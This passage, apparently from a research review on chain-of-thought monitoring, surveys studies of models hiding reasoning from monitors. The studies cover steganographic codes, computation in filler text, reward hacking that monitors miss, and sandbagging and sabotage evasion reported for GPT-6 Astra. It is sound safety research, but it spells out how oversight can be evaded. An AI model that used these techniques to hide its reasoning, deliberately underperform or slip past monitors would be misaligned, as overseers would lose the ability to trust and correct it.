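where |y| is the length of the answer. The first term is high if the model finds its answer likely after its own reasoning. The second is high if the same answer would have been just as likely after the reasoning from the other attempts. Bland working that could come before either a cheat or a real solution therefore earns little, and reasoning that leads specifically to the cheat earns more.

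A code could also earn this reward, since a coded text may predict the answer perfectly. To discourage new codes, *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a constraint that keeps the model's answers to any given reasoning text close to what they were before. This makes it harder for the model to give a text a new private meaning, but it would also tend to preserve a code the model had already learned.

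On the model whose cheats had almost all escaped the monitor, the method raised detection from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the constraint, detection reached 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. The method is a promising repair, but it still left more than six cheats in ten undetected, so it does not justify training that makes cheating harder to detect in the first place.

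### When pressure on answers reaches the reasoning

Training that grades only a model's answers can still change its reasoning. One reason is that most models use the same weights to produce both, so a habit learned for answers, such as not mentioning something unwelcome, can carry over to the reasoning.

The training algorithm opens another route. For an attempt with reasoning z and answer y, a standard method adjusts the weights in the direction

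A [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)],

where A is how far the attempt's reward was above or below the average for that prompt. The same A multiplies both terms. Suppose a model that writes about a shortcut in its reasoning is also more likely to admit it in its answer, and the developer penalises the admission. A falls for those attempts, and the mention in the reasoning becomes less likely along with the admission, although nobody graded the reasoning.

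According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) showed that supervising only a model's output can make it obscure its reasoning, and that this effect can carry over to other tasks. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues found that reasoning could become uninformative to a monitor even without any pressure on the reasoning.

The most detailed evidence comes from Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They trained three models on tasks whose rewards contradicted the instructions. In one task, the model was told to answer within a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it was told to judge two responses that people had rated equally, and rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude. In the third, it was told to write working code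 but rewarded for programs that passed only some of the tests. For comparison, they also trained copies of the same models on rewards that matched the instructions. None of the rewards depended on the models' reasoning.

The models trained on the faulty rewards followed them 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the comparison models. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these cases. In the length task, a model could reason about staying within the limit and then write three times too much. Yan and Hewitt also scored how well the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on by multiplying its success rates on the two groups. The monitor averaged 0.17, while a coin toss would score 0.25.

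This is strong evidence that a clean training signal for the reasoning isn't enough, but weaker evidence of concealment. Writing too much and favouring Gemini take almost no thought, so the models could learn to do either without reasoning about it, which would leave them nothing to report. The results of Yan and Hewitt's remedy are consistent with that explanation. They showed another language model a range of attempts with their rewards, had it guess what the reward favoured, and put the guess into the prompt during training. The models then often said openly what they were doing, and one wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution." The two monitoring scores rose by 0.24 and 0.42 on average.

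Spillover may already affect commercial models, whose developers constantly grade their answers. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and showed no spontaneous obfuscation. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported similar concerns. Spillover is one possible cause, and another is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down.

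### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the chain of thought to training pressure. A technical error in some of Mythos Preview's training environments gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning. In some cases a preference model, which scores text by how likely people are to approve of it, also received the reasoning. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

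The 8% figure measures exposure to the error, not the damage it did. Code that only compares a final number with the right answer would ignore the extra text, whereas a preference model might well give lower scores to reasoning that sounded bad. Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected the model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that there was some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. On SHADE-Arena, which pairs an ordinary task with a covert one, the model succeeded unnoticed about 3.8% of the time when writing long chains of thought, up from about 0% for earlier models. This rise can't be attributed to the error, because a more capable model might have improved anyway.

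Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk that its training had made its alignment evaluations misleading. It rated the overall risk from the model as very low, though higher than for earlier models, and said that its standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable ones. It reached this view partly because its safety case relies little on the chain of thought. Anthropic claims only that if a subject is missing from the text, the text is probably not helping the model reason about that subject step by step. It doesn't claim that reading a model's reasoning reliably shows whether the model is attempting harm. Training on the reasoning could undermine even the weaker claim, since it might teach a model to write about the missing subject in a code.

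Pressure on a model's visible reasoning may still affect later models after a developer removes it. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts that previous models had written. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

The safety organisation Redwood Research thinks the error should have been easy to find. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, it suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward code receives. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 samples are clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would probably have missed an earlier error in Opus 4.6, which exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples near the end of training. For cases like that, Redwood proposes an automated test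 that changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the attempt alone and checks whether the reward changes.

Anthropic's system card for the next generation of models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, disclosed further exposure of reasoning to the reward calculation. According to a news item on the brokerage site Webull, the company's August 2026 risk report says reasoning leaked into the calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes. Anthropic has introduced controls intended to keep the share below 0.1%.

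OpenAI built a system to scan its training runs for a similar error and found one. Some of the language models that graded attempts could read the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI reported that access to the reasoning had no measurable effect on the grader's scores, and that OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference on that measure.

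Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the accidental grading probably did little damage. The reviewer's remaining doubt is about rare events. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to 15 in every million attempts overall. That is too few to shift any average, but training might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading found little change in the properties they measured, and nearly all of them used more affected samples than any released model had. But rare statements like this could disappear faster than those properties change. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed something of this kind.

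Redwood also warns against concentrating on these accidents. It suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because training on answers has spilled over into the reasoning. It thinks that spillover and inherited habits may matter more at OpenAI too than the small share of attempts graded by mistake. If so, a developer could eliminate all of these mistakes and still end up with a model that leaves the most important things out of its written reasoning.

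## How hard hidden reasoning is for language models to learn

A reward for hidden reasoning does no damage if the model can't learn to reason that way. Some safety arguments depend on models being unable to learn it, including Anthropic's claim about subjects missing from Mythos Preview's text.

Experiments in which models learned to use hidden messages or undisguised codes seem to cast doubt on this assumption, since steganographic reasoning looks like a combination of the two skills. Schulz and colleagues tested whether models that can learn each skill separately can also learn to combine them.

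### Three behaviours in one design

In the full test, the model answers an ordinary request while carrying out a hidden calculation with several steps. It follows an encoding scheme to record the result of each step in the visible answer, usually through formatting. To test messaging, the researchers supply the results in the prompt, so the model only has to hide them. To test encoded reasoning, they drop the ordinary request, and the model writes each step as an undisguised code word.

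The researchers switch off the model's chain of thought and have it put the hidden values in its answer. Models have had little control over their chains of thought, so a failure to hide the values there might have come from that lack of control rather than from the difficulty of hidden reasoning.

One of the calculations is a running sum. The model receives numbers x₁, x₂, … and tracks

sₜ = (sₜ₋₁ + xₜ) mod m,

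where "mod m" means the remainder after dividing by m. With m = 2 and inputs of 0 and 1, this is the lamp puzzle again, with 1 for a press of the switch and 0 for no press. A network doesn't strictly need the intermediate steps, because sₜ is also the remainder of x₁ + … + xₜ, and a transformer can add many numbers in parallel. The researchers therefore added a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and a series of moves rearranges them. The order of the moves matters. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed size can follow the ball internally for only a limited number of moves.

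A monitor, GPT-5-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for anything that seemed out of place, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as covert. Ordinary answers averaged between 1.0 and 1.5, while answers with conspicuous insertions averaged 7 or more. "Covert" means only that the text looked normal to a monitor that hadn't been given the schemes. A monitor that had been given them could have read most of them directly.

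### Prompting and reinforcement learning

The researchers first described the schemes to eight leading models, gave two worked examples and asked for ten hidden steps. Several models could send hidden messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, recorded 87% of the values correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2. When reasoning steganographically, the models were almost always either accurate or covert, but not both. On the shell game, none did better by reasoning covertly than by answering immediately. GPT-5.5 could send messages without any examples and improved at encoded reasoning after a few, but no number of examples helped it reason steganographically.

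On the shell game, only GPT-5.5 did better with encoded reasoning than without it. This fits with *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026), which found that leading models reason accurately in well-known ciphers but struggle in obscure ones, and improve only slowly with more training examples. Models may have learned the code words in Schulz's tests so quickly during training because each word stands for one of at most five states, which is much simpler than a cipher for a whole text.

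For reinforcement learning, the researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, and a five-step running sum with m = 2. In the messaging and steganographic runs, the reward was

R = 0.1 f + a [1 − 0.9 (s − 1)/9],

where a is the share of hidden values the model got right, s is the monitor's suspicion score and f is 1 for a correctly formatted answer. Five correct values earn 1.1 if the text looks completely normal, but only 0.2 if it gets the worst suspicion score.

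The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. Its accuracy on steganographic reasoning was still 69% after 760 steps. It would score about the same without using its text for reasoning, since getting the first two values right and guessing the other three would average (2 + 3 × ½)/5 = 70%. It got the first value right and was close to chance from the third onwards. The need for disguise can't explain the failure by itself, because the model learned messaging under the same penalty.

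Letting the model design its own scheme made little difference. Over ten steps, the model reached 98% in encoded reasoning and 99% in messaging, but stayed between 54% and 59% in steganographic reasoning, where guessing would give 50%.

### Fine-tuning on worked examples

Qwen3.6 may have failed only because it never came across a working method, as happened in many of the coin-flip runs. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which describes those runs, reports that the model learned faster the more ready-made coded solutions the researchers mixed into the training batches.

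Supervised fine-tuning removes this obstacle by training the model to imitate correct examples. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models on nine-step running sums with m = 3, and five of them on the shell game as well. Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 training steps. The table gives how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy in the other two behaviours. For runs that never reached 95%, it gives the run's length and final accuracy.

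| Model | Sum: messaging | Sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 (50%) |
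| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 (36%) | Not tested | Not tested |

Models can learn steganographic reasoning, but it is much harder for them than messaging. Six of the eleven attempts succeeded, and those took between 2.4 and 20 times as many steps as messaging.

Some of the failures are also weak evidence. The researchers stopped Inkling's run, and Qwen3.6's run on the shell game, at twice the number of steps that messaging had taken. Every successful run needed at least 2.4 times as many steps as messaging had, so the same cut-off would have turned all six successes into failures. Inkling, by far the largest model in the table with 975 billion parameters, might have learned with more training.

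Learning could also be sudden. On the running sum, Qwen3.6 didn't get a single nine-step sequence entirely right until training step 4,300. It still got fewer than 10% entirely right at around step 9,500, but passed 90% within about 900 more steps. A developer who tested for complete hidden calculations at step 9,000 would have seen little reason to worry. The share of individual values the model got right had been rising slowly, so it would have been a better warning sign.

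### A task full of arbitrary choices

Steganographic reasoning was much easier with one cover task, in which the model had to pack a bag with items of different weights and values by trying random combinations and keeping the best one. Because the combinations are supposed to be random, the model can use its choice of combinations to record hidden values without making the answer look wrong.

GPT-5.5 could do this from a prompt with a few examples. It recorded all 24 steps of a hidden running sum correctly and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without written reasoning (guessing would give 50%). None of the other eight models tested could do so for all 24 steps.

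Reinforcement learning also worked. With a reward for each correct hidden value, Qwen3.6 went from chance to 100% accuracy on a nine-step sum in about twenty training steps. But nobody would reward a deployed model for each correct step of a hidden calculation, so the researchers also tried rewarding only the final answer, still reducing the reward if the text looked suspicious. Qwen3.6 stayed near chance, but a larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, answered every question correctly by step 30. It also learned to record the intermediate values correctly without being directly rewarded for them.

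This is the most worrying result in the paper, because developers train reasoning models by rewarding outcomes. The result is less alarming given that the prompt had described the code, so the model didn't have to invent one, and that the model's text wasn't covert by the researchers' standard. The text's suspicion score averaged 5.2 but had fallen to about 4 when they stopped training at step 40, and it might have dropped further with more training.

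Such tasks may not be rare. Schulz and colleagues point out that realistic agent transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program. Their experiments don't show whether a model could use those choices as easily as the ones in the packing task, where every line has the same layout.

### Checking that models used the hidden text

To find out whether the successful models were reading their own text, the researchers used the planted-error test described earlier, 20 times for each of the nine positions in the hidden sequence.

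In the packing task, the two models trained by reinforcement learning carried the error forward in 84% and 71% of later values. For Qwen3.6, after fine-tuning on the running sum, the rate depended on where the error was. When the researchers changed the first value, only 2.5% of later values followed the mistake, compared with 45% for the fourth value and at least 80% from the fifth onwards. The model could apparently redo a short sum internally but needed its text for a longer one. The failed runs had broken down at about the same point, as one would expect if those models were only sending messages.

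Results for other models were harder to interpret. In Nemotron-3-Super's running sums, 28% of later values followed the error and 43% returned to the correct sequence. With three possible values, guessing would put a third in each group, so it's unclear how much the model relied on its text. Schulz and colleagues call the overall evidence good but not conclusive, because a planted error puts a model in a situation that didn't occur in its training.

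### How much must fit in one pass

If models can learn to hide values and can learn to calculate in code, why is it so hard to do both? Schulz and colleagues suggest that too much has to happen in a single pass through the network, the computation that produces one token. They compare the jobs that each behaviour involves:

| Behaviour | Read back the last value | Work out the next | Record it | Write a sensible answer to something else |
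|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steganographic reasoning in the packing task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

In the packing task, the choice that carries the hidden value requires almost no thought about packing, so the model is effectively doing encoded reasoning, which it can learn quickly.

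The hypothesis fits the results well, but the experiments weren't designed to test it. The packing task is also unusually regular, with each hidden value in the same place on its own line, so the previous value may just have been easier to locate. A direct test could keep that layout and vary how much the choices matter to the answer.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the limit isn't fixed, and fine-tuning eventually got several models past it. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) describes a model that learned to compute a hidden rule entirely inside the network while its text appeared to solve only the stated task. A network that can do more computation in each pass has more capacity for all four jobs.

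### Gains that didn't come from the code

Before this work, the most suggestive result came from Zolkowski and colleagues in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). They asked GPT-4.5 to track a changing state while subtly recording it in unrelated text. With two different encoding schemes, it gave the right final answer about 75.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% when it wasn't asked to encode anything.

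OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. They noticed that the encoding instructions also explained the hidden task more fully than the ordinary prompt did. When they added the explanation to the ordinary prompt, without asking for any encoding, six of the seven models improved by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points. Compared with this fuller prompt, one of the two encoding schemes gave no model an advantage. The other still helped two models, by about 4 and 5 points in a larger follow-up.

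Those two models weren't using the code, though. The values they encoded were no more accurate than guesses, and answers with more correctly encoded values were no more likely to be right. Extra space to write didn't explain the gain either. On the longest sequences, one of the models scored 58% when told to use the scheme but 49% when told just to write a full answer before giving the result. The researchers' best guess is that the instruction prompted the models to work through the task step by step, even though they didn't record the steps as asked.

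The NEST study of February 2026 compared hidden reasoning with meaningless filler text and found that the hidden reasoning gave no additional benefit. Filler is a stricter baseline than an immediate answer, because extra tokens can help a model even if they mean nothing. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 46% to 57%.

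GPT-5.5's 92% score on the packing task would be more convincing if it came with a filler comparison, or with the planted-error test that the researchers ran on the models they trained. Still, filler seems unlikely to explain a jump from chance to 92%, or 24 correct hidden values in a row.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train hidden reasoning directly. They gave Qwen3-235B two school maths problems at once and rewarded a correct answer to the second. A monitor penalised anything in the reasoning about the first problem that seemed relevant to the second. The model wrote empty reasoning for the first problem and answered the second correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the empty reasoning lowered accuracy by about two points, but replacing it with a single random token did not, so its content didn't matter.

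With another reward, they tried to get the model to move its work on the second problem into its reasoning about the first:

R = [second answer correct] − |r₂| / (|r₁| + |r₂|),

where |r₁| and |r₂| are the lengths of the two stretches of reasoning. The bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Once a monitor was also reading the text, the model simply padded its reasoning about the first problem, which makes the fraction smaller without hiding anything. These failures are reassuring about what training finds first, but less so about what a model could learn if the easy tricks didn't work.

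### Control over the chain of thought

Schulz's tests put the hidden values in the answer. To hide reasoning in its chain of thought, a model would also have to control what it writes there. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues measure this control in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (2026). They pair more than 13,000 test problems with instructions about the reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case, and count how often the model complies.

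Models were very bad at this until recently. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that four open models obeyed such instructions only 2.9% of the time on average. After fine-tuning on 240 examples of similar instructions, the average rose to 8.8%. That is still low, but an increase from so little training suggests that the models already had some of the ability. Harmless training can have a similar effect. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) taught models to reason about maths in the voices of different characters and found that this gave them broader control over their reasoning text. Side tasks that needed written reasoning remained much easier to detect, however.

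This barrier has largely disappeared in OpenAI's models. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of thought of similar length. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the reasoning to any significant extent.

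In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer. This shows impressive control, but it isn't steganographic reasoning, because the question required recall and the description of the room didn't help Astra answer it.

To test for hidden reasoning, OpenAI gave Astra software tasks together with hidden maths problems that it normally needs 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra had to conceal each numerical answer in its code without a monitor noticing. It could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw the whole transcript and was looking for irrelevant maths caught it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed at some problems that it could usually solve when given them alone. So better control of the text has not yet let Astra disguise its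 reasoning, at least when OpenAI only asks it to and doesn't train it to.

### Larger models and better codes

Schulz and colleagues made hidden reasoning easier to learn than it would normally be. They told the models what to do, chose calculations much simpler than a plan to escape human control, and usually rewarded every correct step. If models fail under these conditions, they should be even less likely to learn hidden reasoning by accident.

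However, the researchers could afford reinforcement learning only on small and medium-sized models, and they tested the leading ones only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods. Greater capability also seemed to help. GPT-5.5 was the only model to succeed at the packing task from a prompt, and the larger Qwen model learned from outcomes alone when the smaller one couldn't. The fine-tuning results show a less clear trend with size, partly because Inkling's run was so short. I would apply the finding of difficulty only to the models and amounts of training in these experiments, and I expect some of the difficulty to disappear as models improve.

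There may also be codes that are easier to learn. The researchers needed a program to insert the hidden values into existing text, which ruled out codes that reword the answer. They sensibly let models design their own codes too, but the reinforcement learning version used only the 35-billion-parameter model and stopped after about 300 steps. Schulz and colleagues doubt that an easy, inconspicuous code exists for every kind of text. A model might not need one if its work regularly includes text as convenient for hiding values as the text in the packing task.

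A model might not have to invent the code itself. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) found that models had only rudimentary skill at hiding information but did markedly better when given an explicit method. Future models' training data may include such methods. A commenter on *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* suggested adding an identifying string to research of this kind so that developers can filter it out.

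A developer whose training story relies on this difficulty can test it by fine-tuning copies of the model on correct examples of hidden reasoning, with cover tasks taken from the model's actual work, and then planting errors in the text of any copy that succeeds. The training would have to continue well beyond the point where the model learns to send hidden messages, because learning hidden reasoning took up to twenty times as long in Schulz's experiments.

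## Reasoning that never reaches the text

A model can keep its reasoning out of the text without using a hidden code, by reasoning inside the network. How much it can leave out depends on how much the network can compute before it has to write something down.

### Following a ball under five cups

A network makes one pass through its layers to produce each token. A pass can do a huge amount of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. A large problem may therefore fit in a single pass if its chain of dependent steps is short.

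The lamp puzzle has a short chain however often somebody presses the switch, because the network can count the presses all at once and check whether the total is even. The shell game with five cups has no such shortcut, because the order of the moves matters. The network could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of rearrangements, so 1,024 moves take ten rounds. But each round needs the results of the one before, and longer games need more rounds, while the number of layers stays the same.

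Nobody has proved that a cleverer method couldn't solve the cup game in a fixed number of rounds. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and manageable size can solve, and NC¹ is a class in which the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Schulz and colleagues note that the cup game is among the hardest problems in NC¹. A transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the two classes differ, as is generally conjectured, any such transformer must fail at the cup game once the game is long enough.

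The argument is asymptotic, so it implies failure at some length without specifying that length. If one layer could carry out one round, 20 layers would be enough for about a million moves. Theory alone therefore gives little assurance that a model couldn't work through a harmful fifty-step plan without writing it out.

Current models fail far sooner than that. When GPT-5.5 had to answer immediately, it did no better than chance on a 24-step running sum, which a transformer could in theory compute in a single pass. It was limited by what it had learned to do in one pass, and that can improve without any change to the architecture.

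### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify the limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and mark the points that people can read, normally the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between readable points, in the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same thing. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

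Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, it is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length this comes to 11,662, and doubling the text adds only 20. These are single arithmetic operations, so the figure does not mean that the model can take 11,662 steps of anything a person would recognise as reasoning.

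If widely believed conjectures hold, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically can't solve the general problem of choosing the best actions in a partly random world. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. This matters for safety because scheming requires planning.

Opaque serial depth has hardly grown in recent years, at least in models whose designs are public. In Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers have made models think longer mainly by having them write more.

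### Dots in place of reasoning

A model can also use written tokens without putting any reasoning in them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to look for three numbers in a list whose digits in each position sum to a multiple of ten. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers meet this condition. The transformer answered every question correctly when it could first produce a row of dots, but it could not learn the task when it had to answer immediately, even with five times as much training.

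The dots gave the network more places to work. At each dot it could add up one pair of items, and in the next layer check whether a third item completed the sum. It can handle all the pairs at the same time, so it needs many dots but few sequential steps. Dots don't help with a long enough cup game. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots can't take a transformer beyond TC⁰, whereas a written chain of thought can, because the model reads each result back in at the first layer.

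In 2024 this looked like a curiosity. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler. The small network learned to use filler only from worked solutions with independent steps, not from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Human reasoning mostly has dependent steps, so ordinary training text seemed unlikely to teach a model to use filler.

Larger models turned out to pick up the skill without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer:

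| Task | Model | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Solve a chain of simple equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of simple equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |

The gains vary a lot, and one Qwen model of similar size gained nothing on addition. But the models did computation at the dots. When Brauer and colleagues copied DeepSeek's internal state at the dots from one set of equations to another, the model's answer changed about 35% of the time. A later model, Kimi K2.5, could also write the filler itself when asked.

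A row of dots would look strange to any monitor, but the words used as filler don't matter, so ordinary prose could serve if it was easy enough to write. Pfau and colleagues suggest that even repeating the question might work. A model could then write a dull, accurate paragraph about one thing while using the extra computation to work on another. A monitor could not recover the hidden work by decoding the paragraph, because the paragraph would not encode it.

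### How much models can do without writing

Researchers usually track how well a model reasons without text by finding the longest tasks it can do with its written reasoning switched off, measured by how long each task would take a person. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post, draganover (2026) argues that this time horizon grows reliably as models get better at predicting text. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by a language model, the post puts an internal OpenAI model at about 25 minutes, with a range of 15 to 50. If the trend holds, models would reach an hour in 2027.

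Language models have been getting better at predicting text quickly. Researchers measure this by log-perplexity, the pretraining loss averaged over tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase, so the acceleration may differ for other kinds of text.

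A person may spend most of 25 minutes looking things up or trying options one after another, while a network can recall the facts at once and consider many options in parallel, so the figure doesn't measure sequential steps. It also doesn't show whether a model could use 25 minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning to deceive somebody. Still, the trend is hard to reconcile with a training story that assumes a fixed, low ceiling on unwritten reasoning.

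Some limits on unwritten reasoning remain firm. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether models could keep an exact count of something that changed at every step and was not recorded in their context. Models that never wrote the count down eventually lost it, at lengths well within their context windows. Writing helped twelve of thirteen models track a state they could name, but it brought no median improvement in counting.

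### The argument from necessity

These limits support a well-known argument for trusting the chain of thought: a plan that would do serious harm is complex, a model can't carry out a complex plan without written reasoning, and a monitor can read that reasoning, so the monitor will see the plan.

Emmons and colleagues tested a version of this in 2025, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the researchers chose tasks that a model could do well only with a chain of thought, then checked whether it could evade a monitor and still do well. This was difficult for models without substantial help. The result supports the last step of the argument on tasks where the researchers had already shown that written reasoning was necessary.

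The weakest premise is that harmful actions require complex reasoning. Leaving a security check out of a program takes no more thought than including it, and a deliberately wrong answer can take no more thought than a correct one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection when told to evade the monitors, and could sometimes get past them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of steganographic reasoning, and therefore suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

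That is less reassuring than it sounds, because deliberate underperformance is one of those tasks. Developers use tests to find out what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and a model that can fail tests on purpose without being noticed could deliberately fail these tests too.

A complicated harm can also consist of simple acts. An agent that leaves one weakness in each of ten programs over a month doesn't have to keep the whole scheme in mind, because it can decide each case separately and the programs record what it has done. A model that read about an attack method during pretraining may only have to remember it. The premise holds best for harms that require a new plan, with many decisions that depend on earlier ones, against defences the model hasn't met.

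The second premise wrongly assumes that a complex task must take many sequential steps. Searching a list for three matching items gets harder very quickly as the list grows, yet the small network managed it with only dots in place of written reasoning. A network may be able to choose among thousands of options in one pass if it can weigh them independently. The developer therefore has to show, with evidence from the current model rather than last year's, that the plan in question requires a long chain of steps and that the chain is too long for the model to complete without writing it out.

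Turning off the chain of thought and asking for an immediate answer can underestimate how well a model reasons without writing. DeepSeek V3 solves 31% of the equation problems this way, but 61% with some dots as filler. A fair test would allow filler and would also fine-tune the model to do the task without written reasoning, to find abilities that prompting doesn't bring out.

The last premise fails if the model can reason in a disguised code, so the argument depends heavily on how hard such a code is to learn. Even plain text may reveal less than the argument assumes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a readable token shows part of a computation at one moment and need not explain it. For example, an agent might list which servers accept connections in order to repair them or to break in. They also expect that a developer who fine-tuned a model to evade its monitor would eventually succeed,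 so the results of Emmons and colleagues hold for models that nobody has trained to do so.

The absence of an attack from the chain of thought is strong evidence that the model isn't planning one only if the model needs to reason in writing to plan that attack and isn't hiding the reasoning in a code. The developer has to argue that both conditions hold for each harm separately, and again for each new model.

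### Passing vectors instead of words

The argument from necessity also assumes that the model has to pass its results through words. At the end of a pass, a network converts a vector, which is a long list of numbers, into probabilities for the next token, then picks one token and discards the rest. In 2024 Hao and colleagues proposed COCONUT, a method that skips this conversion and feeds the vector back into the network as the next input.

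Reasoning in vectors instead of text is attractive because a vector can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 152,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has room for 32,768. The network can therefore keep several possibilities open instead of reducing an unfinished intermediate result to one token.

When a model passes vectors rather than words from one step to the next, nothing forces its reasoning into readable form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if people can't read the vectors, the hidden depth of the chain is roughly the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of vector steps. For a network like the largest Gemma 3, a thousand such steps would have a depth of about 11.7 million, compared with 11,662 when every step ends in a word.

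Vectors would also be harder to read than drifting text. Tokens start with the meanings people give them, because the model learned them by imitating human writing, but the new vectors have no such starting point. Training can also shape vectors more directly, because the algorithm can adjust every number to suit the later steps, as it did with the pixels in CycleGAN. Redwood Research considers this direct shaping an especially likely way for a representation to become hard to monitor.

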